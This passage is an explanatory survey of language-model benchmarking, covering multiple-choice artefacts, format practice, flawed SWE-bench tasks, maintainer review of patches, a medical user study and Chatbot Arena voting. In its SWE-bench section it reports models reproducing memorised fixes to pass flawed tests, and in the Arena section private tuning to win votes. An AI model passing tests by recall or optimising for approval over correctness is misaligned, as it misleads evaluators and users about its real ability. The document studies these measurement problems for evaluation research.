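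Across five leading audio models, AUC was 0.65. Open-ended answers averaged 0.54 on questions the models had got right in multiple choice and 0.34 on those they had got wrong. Leaving aside the 39% of cases with middling marks, the results were:

| | Good open-ended answer | Poor open-ended answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Right option** | 21% | 19% |
| **Wrong option** | 6% | 15% |

In these clearer cases, models that chose the correct option still gave a poor open-ended answer nearly half the time. One question was when the first customer speaks in a recording of about ten minutes. All five models chose the correct time, 08:12, from the list. Without the list, none gave that time, although two found the event and quoted the customer's opening sentence word for word.

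Part of the mismatch comes from the marking. A model can lose marks over timestamps, which most of the secondary points on the checklists require but the multiple-choice version doesn't.

*LongAudioSpan* also shows how hard it is to remove clues in advance. Huang and colleagues discarded questions that a language model could answer without the audio, but GPT-5.4 still scored 40.9% with only the questions and options.

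*TutorCaseBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in tutoring. Eleven recent models were better at choosing a suitable strategy for a struggling student than at writing a suitable response, and the best model succeeded in only 55.8% of the written cases. But the two formats used different items and marking rules, so this is weaker evidence than a matched comparison would give.

### When the options help

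A researcher can keep multiple choice but delay the options until the model has worked on the question. Raman and colleagues tested this with 27 models and 15 benchmarks. They measured how far a model's score with *k* options exceeds what it would get by answering what it can without them and guessing the rest:

*E* = *A*_MC − (*A*_free + (1 − *A*_free)/*k*)

Here *A*_MC is accuracy with options and *A*_free is accuracy without them. A model that answers 60% of four-option questions correctly without seeing the options should reach 70% with them by guessing at random on the rest. If it scores 82%, *E* is 12 points.

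Large models scored well above their level without answer options when they could see the options while reasoning. When models reasoned before seeing the options and then picked a letter immediately, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their performance without options. Replacing one option with a version of "none of the above" also reduced the advantage of seeing the options, but making the wrong options harder did not reliably do so.

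Delaying the options works less well for reasoning models, because they always write out some reasoning before they answer and can start again once the options appear. Piercy and colleagues found something similar in video agents, systems that decide step by step which parts of a video to inspect. They had three agents search without the options, then showed the options at the last step. In all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, the score was within 3.4 points of the ordinary multiple-choice score. Most of the help from the options came when the agent chose its answer, after the search was over.

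### When a model knows the answer but picks the wrong option

Multiple choice can also make a model look worse than it is. In one *LongAudioSpan* question, all five models summarised a recording correctly in their own words, but four of them chose a wrong, more dramatic summary when given the options.

Less capable models may also struggle to turn an answer into a letter. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 open models without worked examples. On HellaSwag, the models averaged 34.4% by letter and 70.8% by cloze scoring. The task in HellaSwag is to continue a text, which is close to what models do in pre-training. On MMLU, the models scored higher by letter (63.6%) than by cloze (40.1%), partly because many of its questions only make sense with the options in view. Adding up to ten worked examples narrowed these gaps but did not close them.

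The HellaSwag cloze score may overstate the models' ability, however. People wrote the correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a model could prefer the correct ending just because it reads more naturally. Chandak and colleagues cite a test in which models scored up to 70% on HellaSwag without seeing the question. The models' real ability is probably between the two scores.

A deeper reason for these mismatches may be that models don't store a fact once and use it everywhere. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 simple facts, such as the capital of France, through the training of two open OLMo models. They tested each fact in six forms:

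- continuing a sentence;
- filling in a blank;
- answering an open-ended question;
- choosing the correct option;
- choosing the incorrect option;
- judging whether a statement is true.

If a model had a single store of facts, a fact available in one form should also be available in any other form the model could handle. A model counted as able to handle a form if it could reliably retrieve at least a quarter of the facts that way. The expected fact was unavailable in 47.9% of the 1,031 testable cases for the smaller model and in 50.3% for the larger one.

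Multiple choice was a poor predictor of the other forms. Facts that a model could already retrieve by choosing or judging became available on time in 3–42% of cases, depending on the forms compared. For facts it could retrieve by producing the answer, the range was 40–90%. (Both ranges leave out true-or-false judgement as the form being predicted.)

The failure rate depends on how sure the model has to be before a fact counts as available, and it ranged from 33.5% to 50.9% with other thresholds. The test also checks only the first token of the answer, so it can miss a correct answer that starts with other words, such as "The capital is Paris". But Elhelo and colleagues found further evidence inside finished models. In one set of tests, switching off a small group of components cut accuracy on a fact in one form by 29–89% on average, while accuracy on the same fact in other forms, and on other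 facts in the same form, changed by 8% at most. Different forms of a question therefore seem to rely partly on different parts of the network.

### The case for multiple choice

Frederick J. Kelly introduced multiple-choice questions in 1916 as a quick, objective alternative to marking essays, and speed and objectivity are still the main arguments for them. A program can check a letter against an answer key without a judge model, and anyone who repeats the marking will get the same result. Even Chandak and colleagues accept that multiple choice reliably measures how well a model does on multiple-choice tests. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside answer-matching scores, because the matching model might wrongly accept a vague answer or several answers at once.

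Judge models have serious faults, particularly without a reference answer. When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini marked answers without one, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers that they accepted. In the video study, two judges' average ratings of the same answers differed by up to 14.7 points out of 100. When the same answers were scored three times, the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.65 points, so a judge can be consistent and still be much stricter than another.

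The advantages of multiple choice are smaller in practice than they sound. The official marking program for QBench-Video, one of the video benchmarks, gave a model 17.3% when it was tested without the videos. A more flexible program gave the same answers 50.8%, because 562 of the 868 answers were letters in brackets, which the official program rejected. Across 17 models, multiple choice was also no cheaper than answer matching with DeepSeek-V3, because the models wrote longer replies when they had options to check.

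The strongest argument for multiple choice is that it often ranks models in a similar order to open-ended questions. In *LongAudioSpan*, all five proprietary models beat all the open ones in both formats. Four of the five also kept the same order, but Gemini 3 Flash went from fourth in multiple choice to first in open-ended answers. Chandak and colleagues also found significant changes in rank on the questions they kept from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Multiple choice is therefore more trustworthy for telling strong models from weak ones than for ranking models of similar ability. Similar rankings are also little help in measuring an alignment tax, which requires comparing two versions of the same model, because training can change how a model uses the answer options as well as what it knows.

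## How much of a score gain comes from practising the format?

Two models that know the same things can get different scores because one has had more practice at the kind of question on the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 base models and found that this practice explained nearly all of the lead that newer models had over older ones trained with the same amount of compute.

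### Training on the test task

Training on the test task means training on material that resembles a benchmark's task or format but doesn't include its test questions. Researchers agree that training on the test questions is wrong, because the model can then recite the answers. A model that has practised only on similar questions still has to answer new ones.

Developers give models this practice in several ways. The makers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 put instruction data into pre-training, and the makers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pre-training text to look more like question answering. The teams behind Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pre-training mixtures partly by how well models trained on them scored on benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider such methods acceptable, or at least impossible to prevent.

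For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA used the training questions of many public benchmarks, but not the test questions, as seeds for large numbers of new synthetic ones. When it added this material to the later training of a base model, the model's GPQA score rose from 30.8% to 41.9%, but its MMLU-Pro score rose only from 64.8% to 66.6%. Many of the synthetic answers included relevant facts and reasoning, so the gains could come from knowledge as well as from practising the format.

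Test questions themselves also leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models could reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt.

### Giving every model the same practice

The 56 models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated the computation used to train each one as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For Llama 2 7B, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, that gives 8.4 × 10²² arithmetic operations. They divided the models into those from before and after November 2023, because technical reports began to mention the use of instruction data and similar practices at about that time. At equal computation, the newer models scored 7.3 points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K.

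Most developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers couldn't look up how much practice each model had already had. Instead, they gave every model a lot of extra practice. This should remove the newer models' lead if it came from practice, but not if it came from knowledge.

For MMLU, the training material was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from a training set that comes with the benchmark. These questions come from other tests, including ARC and the reading-comprehension test RACE, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 mathematics problems. Every model went through its material three times.

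After the extra training, the gap between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. On MMLU, the newer models finished half a point behind. The older models had gained far more from the training, and some went from random guessing to scoring well above chance.

The researchers then tried to reproduce the original gap. They trained copies of the larger older models on the practice material for a single pass. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. Further training for both groups narrowed the gap to 0.6 points. This is good evidence that practice is enough to produce a lead of that size, although it doesn't prove that the newer models got theirs in the same way.

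### The regression, term by term

The 7.3 points come from fitting this equation to the models' scores:

*A* = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + θ*N* + *r*

- *A* is the model's accuracy.
- *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU.
- *C* is the computation used in pre-training, and *c*ₑ is a threshold on the same logarithmic scale. Below the threshold the first term is zero, so extra computation doesn't help.
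- α is the accuracy gained for each further step in log *C* above the threshold.
- *N* is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one.
- θ is the average lead of newer models at equal computation.

Suppose an older model scores 0.25 on MMLU at 10²² operations, and accuracy rises by 0.15 for every tenfold increase in computation. An older model with 10²³ operations should then score 0.40. A newer one with the same computation should score 0.473, because θ, the newer model's advantage at equal computation, is 0.073. After the extra training, θ is −0.005.

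Practice on 64,000 questions also lowered the threshold in the older models, from 1.3 × 10²² operations to 5.6 × 10²⁰, a factor of about 23. Researchers call an ability emergent if it seems to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. On MMLU, much of that suddenness came from the test format.

On its own, θ reflects everything that changed after November 2023. To isolate the effect of practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared each model's scores before and after the extra training. They attributed 7.1 points of the lead on MMLU to practice and −0.4 to everything else, with a standard error of 0.9 on the second figure. On GSM8K the estimates were 16.8 points and 0.0, with a standard error of 3.2 on the second, so there could still be a real improvement of up to about six points in mathematics.

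### The same questions in two formats

The study's most convincing test changes only the format of the questions. ARC and HellaSwag normally use cloze scoring, which leaves the answer options out of the prompt. The researchers scored the 56 models that way, then tested them on the same questions in multiple-choice format. They then fine-tuned the models on the MMLU practice set and repeated the multiple-choice test.

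| Gap between newer and older models | Cloze scoring | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. If newer models had memorised the test items, or knew more science, they should have had an advantage under cloze scoring too. Their advantage appeared only when they had to choose from a list, so it probably came from being better at multiple choice.

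Switching MMLU to cloze scoring also removed the newer models' lead, leaving a gap of 0.8 points. This is weaker evidence, because cloze scoring works poorly for many MMLU questions and could miss a real difference in knowledge.

### What equal scores leave open

The adjustment equalises scores on one test and doesn't measure anything outside it. A newer model might write better code or hold a better conversation than an older one and still have the same adjusted MMLU score. The score also wouldn't show whether the practice questions had harmed other abilities.

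The extra training may have produced equal scores by uncovering ability that the older models already had, or by teaching them something new. The first explanation is more plausible for MMLU, since reading-comprehension questions are a poor way to learn virology or law. It is much less clear for GSM8K, because 600,000 mathematics problems could teach a model a good deal of mathematics.

Practising the format doesn't help a model that lacks the knowledge being tested. *It's All Training* (2026) describes two models with 600 million parameters, one pre-trained on Wikipedia and the other on educational documents. Neither gave valid multiple-choice answers at first. After fine-tuning on ordinary conversations and 39,852 of the MMLU practice questions, they scored 24.0% and 25.6% on MMLU, no better than guessing. Pre-training each model took roughly 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations, which is almost exactly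 the threshold that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found for models with plenty of practice, so the two results are consistent.

*How2Everything* (2026), a paper on writing how-to instructions, uses a similar idea to distinguish format learning from real improvement. It applied the same post-training to earlier and later versions of one model, Olmo 3 7B, reasoning that format learning should help them about equally. Reinforcement learning produced much larger gains in later versions, which the paper takes as evidence against a format effect. But a model with more knowledge also has more for format practice to uncover, so the result doesn't rule out a format effect.

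The adjustment also assumes that practice eventually stops helping, and that every model has had enough to reach that point. This seems to hold for MMLU but not for every benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, the newer models' lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points, perhaps partly because most of the practice questions had four options and MMLU-Pro has ten. On a version of MMLU-Pro cut to four options, the lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant.

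Comparing models at equal training computation can also hide useful progress. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B and took a similar amount of computation to train, but it has about a ninth of the parameters, so it needs much less computation to run.

None of the 56 models is newer than June 2024, so the size of the effect may be different today, and the estimates don't directly cover the leading closed models. The researchers also repeated the comparison on 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, where the lead on MMLU fell from 6.3 points to 0.1.

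### Do benchmarks agree once every model has practised?

If uneven practice distorts scores, it should also make benchmarks disagree about which models are best. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training questions, producing 1,464 models, and compared the rankings before and after.

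Kendall's τ measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Its average rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after fine-tuning. Leaving ties aside, two benchmarks agreed on an average of 76% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Fine-tuning might have created this agreement by making the models more alike. To check, Zhang and colleagues ranked the base models, before any fine-tuning, by how well they predicted ordinary text from 2025. That ranking agreed closely with the later benchmark rankings (τ = 0.78), so the agreement probably reflects differences between the models that already existed.

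The improvement may be somewhat overstated. The researchers excluded six benchmarks where fine-tuning gave odd results, such as failing to help more than a fifth of the models. They also tested no model above 14 billion parameters. Many newer benchmarks have no training questions, and some companies don't let outsiders easily fine-tune their models, so the method is hard to apply where saturation is most pressing.

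Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a model's potential, meaning what it can achieve after adaptation. This helps people choosing a model to fine-tune, but people who will use the model as released need the ordinary score. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both.

The gain can also depend on the practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

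Their alternative uses reinforcement learning and needs only one example with a known answer. After practising on that example, the model answers each benchmark question many times without seeing the answer key, and training rewards the replies that match its most common answer. On MATH-500, models scored about as well on questions held back from this training as on the ones they had practised.

Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to models that other teams had fine-tuned from it. Afterwards, the fine-tuned models' average lead of 27 points almost disappeared, except that DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's outputs, kept its advantage. They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. But their method is itself a form of reinforcement learning, so the result could also mean that the original gains were real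 and easy to reproduce.

### When a model knows the answer but can't give the letter

To answer a multiple-choice question by letter, a model has to connect its answer with the label beside it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) named this skill multiple-choice symbol binding. A model that binds well should choose the same answer however the options are ordered. The skill is separate from knowledge, because a model can consistently choose the same wrong answer.

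*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) found signs of the two steps inside models. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict a model's choice from its internal activity. The classifiers could predict which option the model would choose right after it had read the last option, but they could detect the corresponding letter only later.

A model can work out the right answer to a multiple-choice question but fail to give its letter. Castillo, Liu and colleagues found in *Steerable by Design* (2026) that early versions of their model, Mancelle-3B, answered such questions with paragraphs that contained the right answer, even when the prompt asked for just the letter. They added 36,000 "multiple-choice binding" examples to the model's fine-tuning data, about 2.9% of the total. One example lists four labelled statements, such as "He is very angry" with the label C, and asks for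 the label of one of them. Because the prompt contains the answer, the model can learn how to use labels from this example, but not facts about the world.

If binding practice raises a benchmark score, the old score understated the knowledge the model already had, and the new one is closer to it. It is hard to say how much of Mancelle-3B's final score comes from binding practice, because the same fine-tuning included 99,842 of the MMLU practice questions.

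Other developers have added format practice for similar reasons. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes a model limited to 2.6 trillion pre-training tokens, while SmolLM2, another small model, had needed 6 trillion to score above chance on MMLU when answering by letter. Gamayun's developers generated multiple-choice questions for post-training, using only documents from the pre-training data because new facts at that stage might make the model more likely to invent things. In *Fine-Tune on the Format*, Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin propose using such practice only for measurement. They fine-tune unfinished models on separate multiple-choice questions before testing them, so that developers can compare training runs before the models would otherwise have learned to answer by letter.

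## Do higher scores mean a more useful model?

People who choose a model by its benchmark score assume that the score predicts results on real work, so that 80% on a coding test is a dependable guide to how many real coding jobs the model can do. They also assume that differences in score predict differences in results, so that a model with 83% is a better choice than one with 80%.

A benchmark can rank models correctly without predicting how well they will do at work, and the reverse is also possible. If every model did exactly half as well at work as on a test, the scores would be far too high but would still rank the models correctly. If every model's results at work fell within ten points of its score, people could use the scores to predict roughly how well each model would do, but a three-point lead would be weak evidence that one model was better at the work.

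### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainer

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model gets a description of a real problem and the project's code from before the fix, and changes the code to solve the problem. A program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen to check that the changes fix the problem and break nothing else.

In a real project, a patch also has to satisfy a maintainer, someone responsible for the project's code, who reads it and decides whether to merge it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to judge 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a patch came from a person or a model.

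The maintainers also judged 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, success rates averaged 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some were badly written, but others didn't solve the problem or broke other code.

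This is strong evidence against reading a SWE-bench score as the share of real problems a model can fix to a project's satisfaction, but weaker evidence about differences between models. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be zero.

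Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, because many of the additional patches that passed were poorly written. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after comments, and METR expects that better prompting would solve many of the problems. The patches were also small. The human versions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR study. That study covered 18 tasks and relied on METR's own reviewers.

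The gap may help explain METR's finding in early 2025 that AI tools slowed open-source developers down, even though the best models of the time could already solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI helped make SWE-bench Verified the standard coding benchmark, then stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations caused the remaining failures.

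OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests require a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs but the description covers only one of them.

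OpenAI also looked for signs that models had seen the answers in training. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did this from the task's identifier alone.

A model can pass a flawed test by relying on memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned the later software version that introduced a setting the tests required. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score rose over the previous six months. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by guessing, but a model could gain that many points without getting better at programming.

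Later scores raise the same doubt. In its audit, OpenAI found 82 flawed tasks, 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0%, according to Digital Applied (2026), a web agency. To score that high, it must have passed at least 57 of the 82. Either it had been exposed to the fixes, or it guessed unstated requirements correctly, or the audit was too strict.

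The audit may have been strict. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that only 5–10% of the tasks were flawed. When METR's maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for just one of 27 problems. A patch rejected by an unfair test can still be wrong.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct patches and others accept incomplete ones, so the flaws can lower or raise a score.

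### Grading code by a maintainer's standards

FrontierCode is designed to build the maintainer's judgement into the benchmark. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source developers write tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* lists the grading criteria, which include correctness, the quality of the model's own tests, style, and whether the patch stays within the scope of the task. A patch that fails an essential requirement scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

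Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter grading. It also gives more weight to things a good developer would do without being told, such as fixing the same bug in a second place where it occurs. Cognition tested eight models on both versions:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
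| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The gap between the best and worst models grew from 10.7 points to 27.8. Grok 4.7 was less than six points behind GPT-6 Astra on the old version and more than 14 behind on the new one. SWE-2 fell from third to sixth. None of these models was close to the maximum score on version 1.1, so a benchmark can understate large differences between models long before it is saturated.

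In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the top score on FrontierCode 2.0 to 49.1%, according to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*.

FrontierCode scores are probably a better guide to useful code than SWE-bench Verified scores, because the grading covers much of what the maintainers in METR's study complained about. But the criteria are still fixed in advance, and it would take a similar study to show that maintainers accept more patches from models with higher scores.

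### Good medical answers that don't reach the patient

The usefulness of a model that gives the public medical advice depends on what people tell it and what they do with its answer, whereas a coding agent can do much of its work alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study that tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK, led from the University of Oxford. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each from five choices, ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

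Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group provided 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

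| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People using a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, roughly the difference between 33% and 46%.

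The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of the conversations. When they didn't, it was often because people had left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the missing details came up later in only seven of those. Many people also failed to use a correct suggestion when they got one. A model typically suggested about two conditions, only 34% of them correct, and the conditions its users chose were not much more likely to be right. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

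Bean and colleagues checked whether ordinary benchmark scores could have predicted these results. They took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a multiple-choice test based on medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score on each topic with its users' results. The scores were largely unrelated to how users did. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users were right less than 20% of the time. MedQA lists the options, which can help a model, but this can't be the main reason for the gap, because the models also did well at naming conditions without a list.

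A language model playing the patient was not a good substitute for real participants either. The simulated patients identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, more often than real people did, and their results on a scenario didn't predict how often real people would identify one.

The study is good evidence that a medical exam score doesn't predict how much a model will help the public. But three models are too few to show whether a model with a higher score helps more than one with a lower score. All three are from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. MedQA wouldn't show that improvement, because its questions already contain the relevant details. This limitation also matters for the alignment tax, because instruction tuning could lower a model's MedQA score by a point while making it far better at asking about what a patient has forgotten to mention.

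### Chat rankings based on votes

Asking people which answer they prefer avoids some of these problems. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

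*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%.

Unlike exam questions, votes reflect people's real requests and tastes, but developers can tune models to win them too. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million of these contests from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

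In the researchers' simulation, choosing the best of ten versions added about 100 points. Some of such a gain is luck. If ten versions are equally good and each rating has a typical error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. A gain of 100 points must therefore come mostly from versions that voters prefer, unless the ratings are extremely noisy. Private testing helps a developer find those versions, so competitors without it are at a disadvantage even if their models are just as good.

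Data from the site was also valuable for training. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena data, while 83 models with openly available weights shared less than a third.

Singh and colleagues describe the result as overfitting to the Arena. Several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site. The experiment shows that training for this kind of contest can make a model much better at winning it. That may benefit people who use chatbots as Arena visitors do. It is much less useful to someone who wants correct accounts or safe medical advice, because a voter can prefer a wrong answer without noticing the mistake.

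### What benchmarks predict well

Scores are still useful for prediction, since a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Even before Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same practice, two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order about three-quarters of the time. If each benchmark measured only its own quirks, that figure would be close to half.

Scores can also predict success on new kinds of questions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Zhou and colleagues, rates questions on 18 scales by how much knowledge, reasoning and other abilities they demand. Each of the 15 models in the study then gets a profile of the demands it can handle. Comparing a model's profile with the demands of a new question predicted whether the model would answer correctly, even on benchmarks not used to build the predictor.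 This result is stronger than a correlation between total scores, because it covers individual questions and gives a reason for each prediction. However, the method still predicts only test answers, and a profile of the model alone can't account for users' behavior, such as a patient leaving out a symptom.

Over several years, higher scores have accompanied large gains at real work. In Epoch AI and METR's MirrorCode, models must recreate whole programs without seeing the original code. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, for $251. The researchers estimated that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, compared with about 30% for the best models a year earlier. The programs are public, so models may have memorized some of the code,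 although early checks suggested that this wasn't the main factor.

In November 2026, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days and built a working operating system from an empty folder, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

Much of this progress did not show up on older tests because scores were already near the maximum. The best SWE-bench Verified score rose by only six points in the six months before OpenAI abandoned it, and MMLU scores had been near the ceiling for longer. A flat score on an old benchmark is therefore poor evidence that models have stopped improving.

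### Why a test can track years but not months

A benchmark can accurately measure progress over several years and still be nearly useless for choosing between current models, partly because it has a limited number of questions. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* reported the leading scores on SWE-bench Verified in November 2025 as 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, 77.9% for GPT-5.1 Codex Max and 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. With 500 tasks, the standard error of the gap between two such scores is about 2.6 points. Opus 4.5 was 1.2 standard errors ahead of GPT-5.1 Codex Max and 1.8 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, so neither lead is statistically significant at the usual 95% level. (Comparing the models task by task could be more precise, but requires their results on each task.) Opus 4.5 was about ten standard errors ahead of the best models of early 2025, which had scored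 up to 52%.

More questions would reduce this error, but they wouldn't fix a mismatch between the test and the work. Suppose each extra point on a test goes with *b* extra points of success at work, and predictions for a single model are typically wrong by σ points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance that the model with the higher score is really the better worker is

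*P* = Φ( *b*(*S*₁ − *S*₂) / (σ√2) )

where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the two scores and Φ converts the result into a probability. Take *b* = 0.5 and σ = 5. With a gap of 40 points, typical of models released years apart, the probability is 99.8%. With a gap of two points it is 56%, barely better than tossing a coin. The test is the same in both cases and equally good at predicting results.

Indexes that combine many benchmarks have the same limitation. Epoch AI puts the original GPT-4, from March 2023, at 126 on its Capabilities Index, with an uncertainty range of about 121 to 130. That range includes its estimates for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released in the first half of 2024. GPT-6 Astra, at 166, is far above that range. But Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by only two points overall, and Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that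 Fable 5.1 leads on software, 167 to 164.

Results published in November 2026 differ by type of work in the same way. Hindustan Times gives these scores, using Claude Mythos 5.2 for the science test and Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, for the other two:

| Benchmark | Claude 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
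| AutomationBench (business tasks) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research) | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |

Someone automating office work might reasonably try Gemini 4 Carbon first, even though it comes last on the other two tests. The rankings also change quickly. About a week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it first on Terminal-Bench-Science, with Fable 5.2 still ahead on the overall index.

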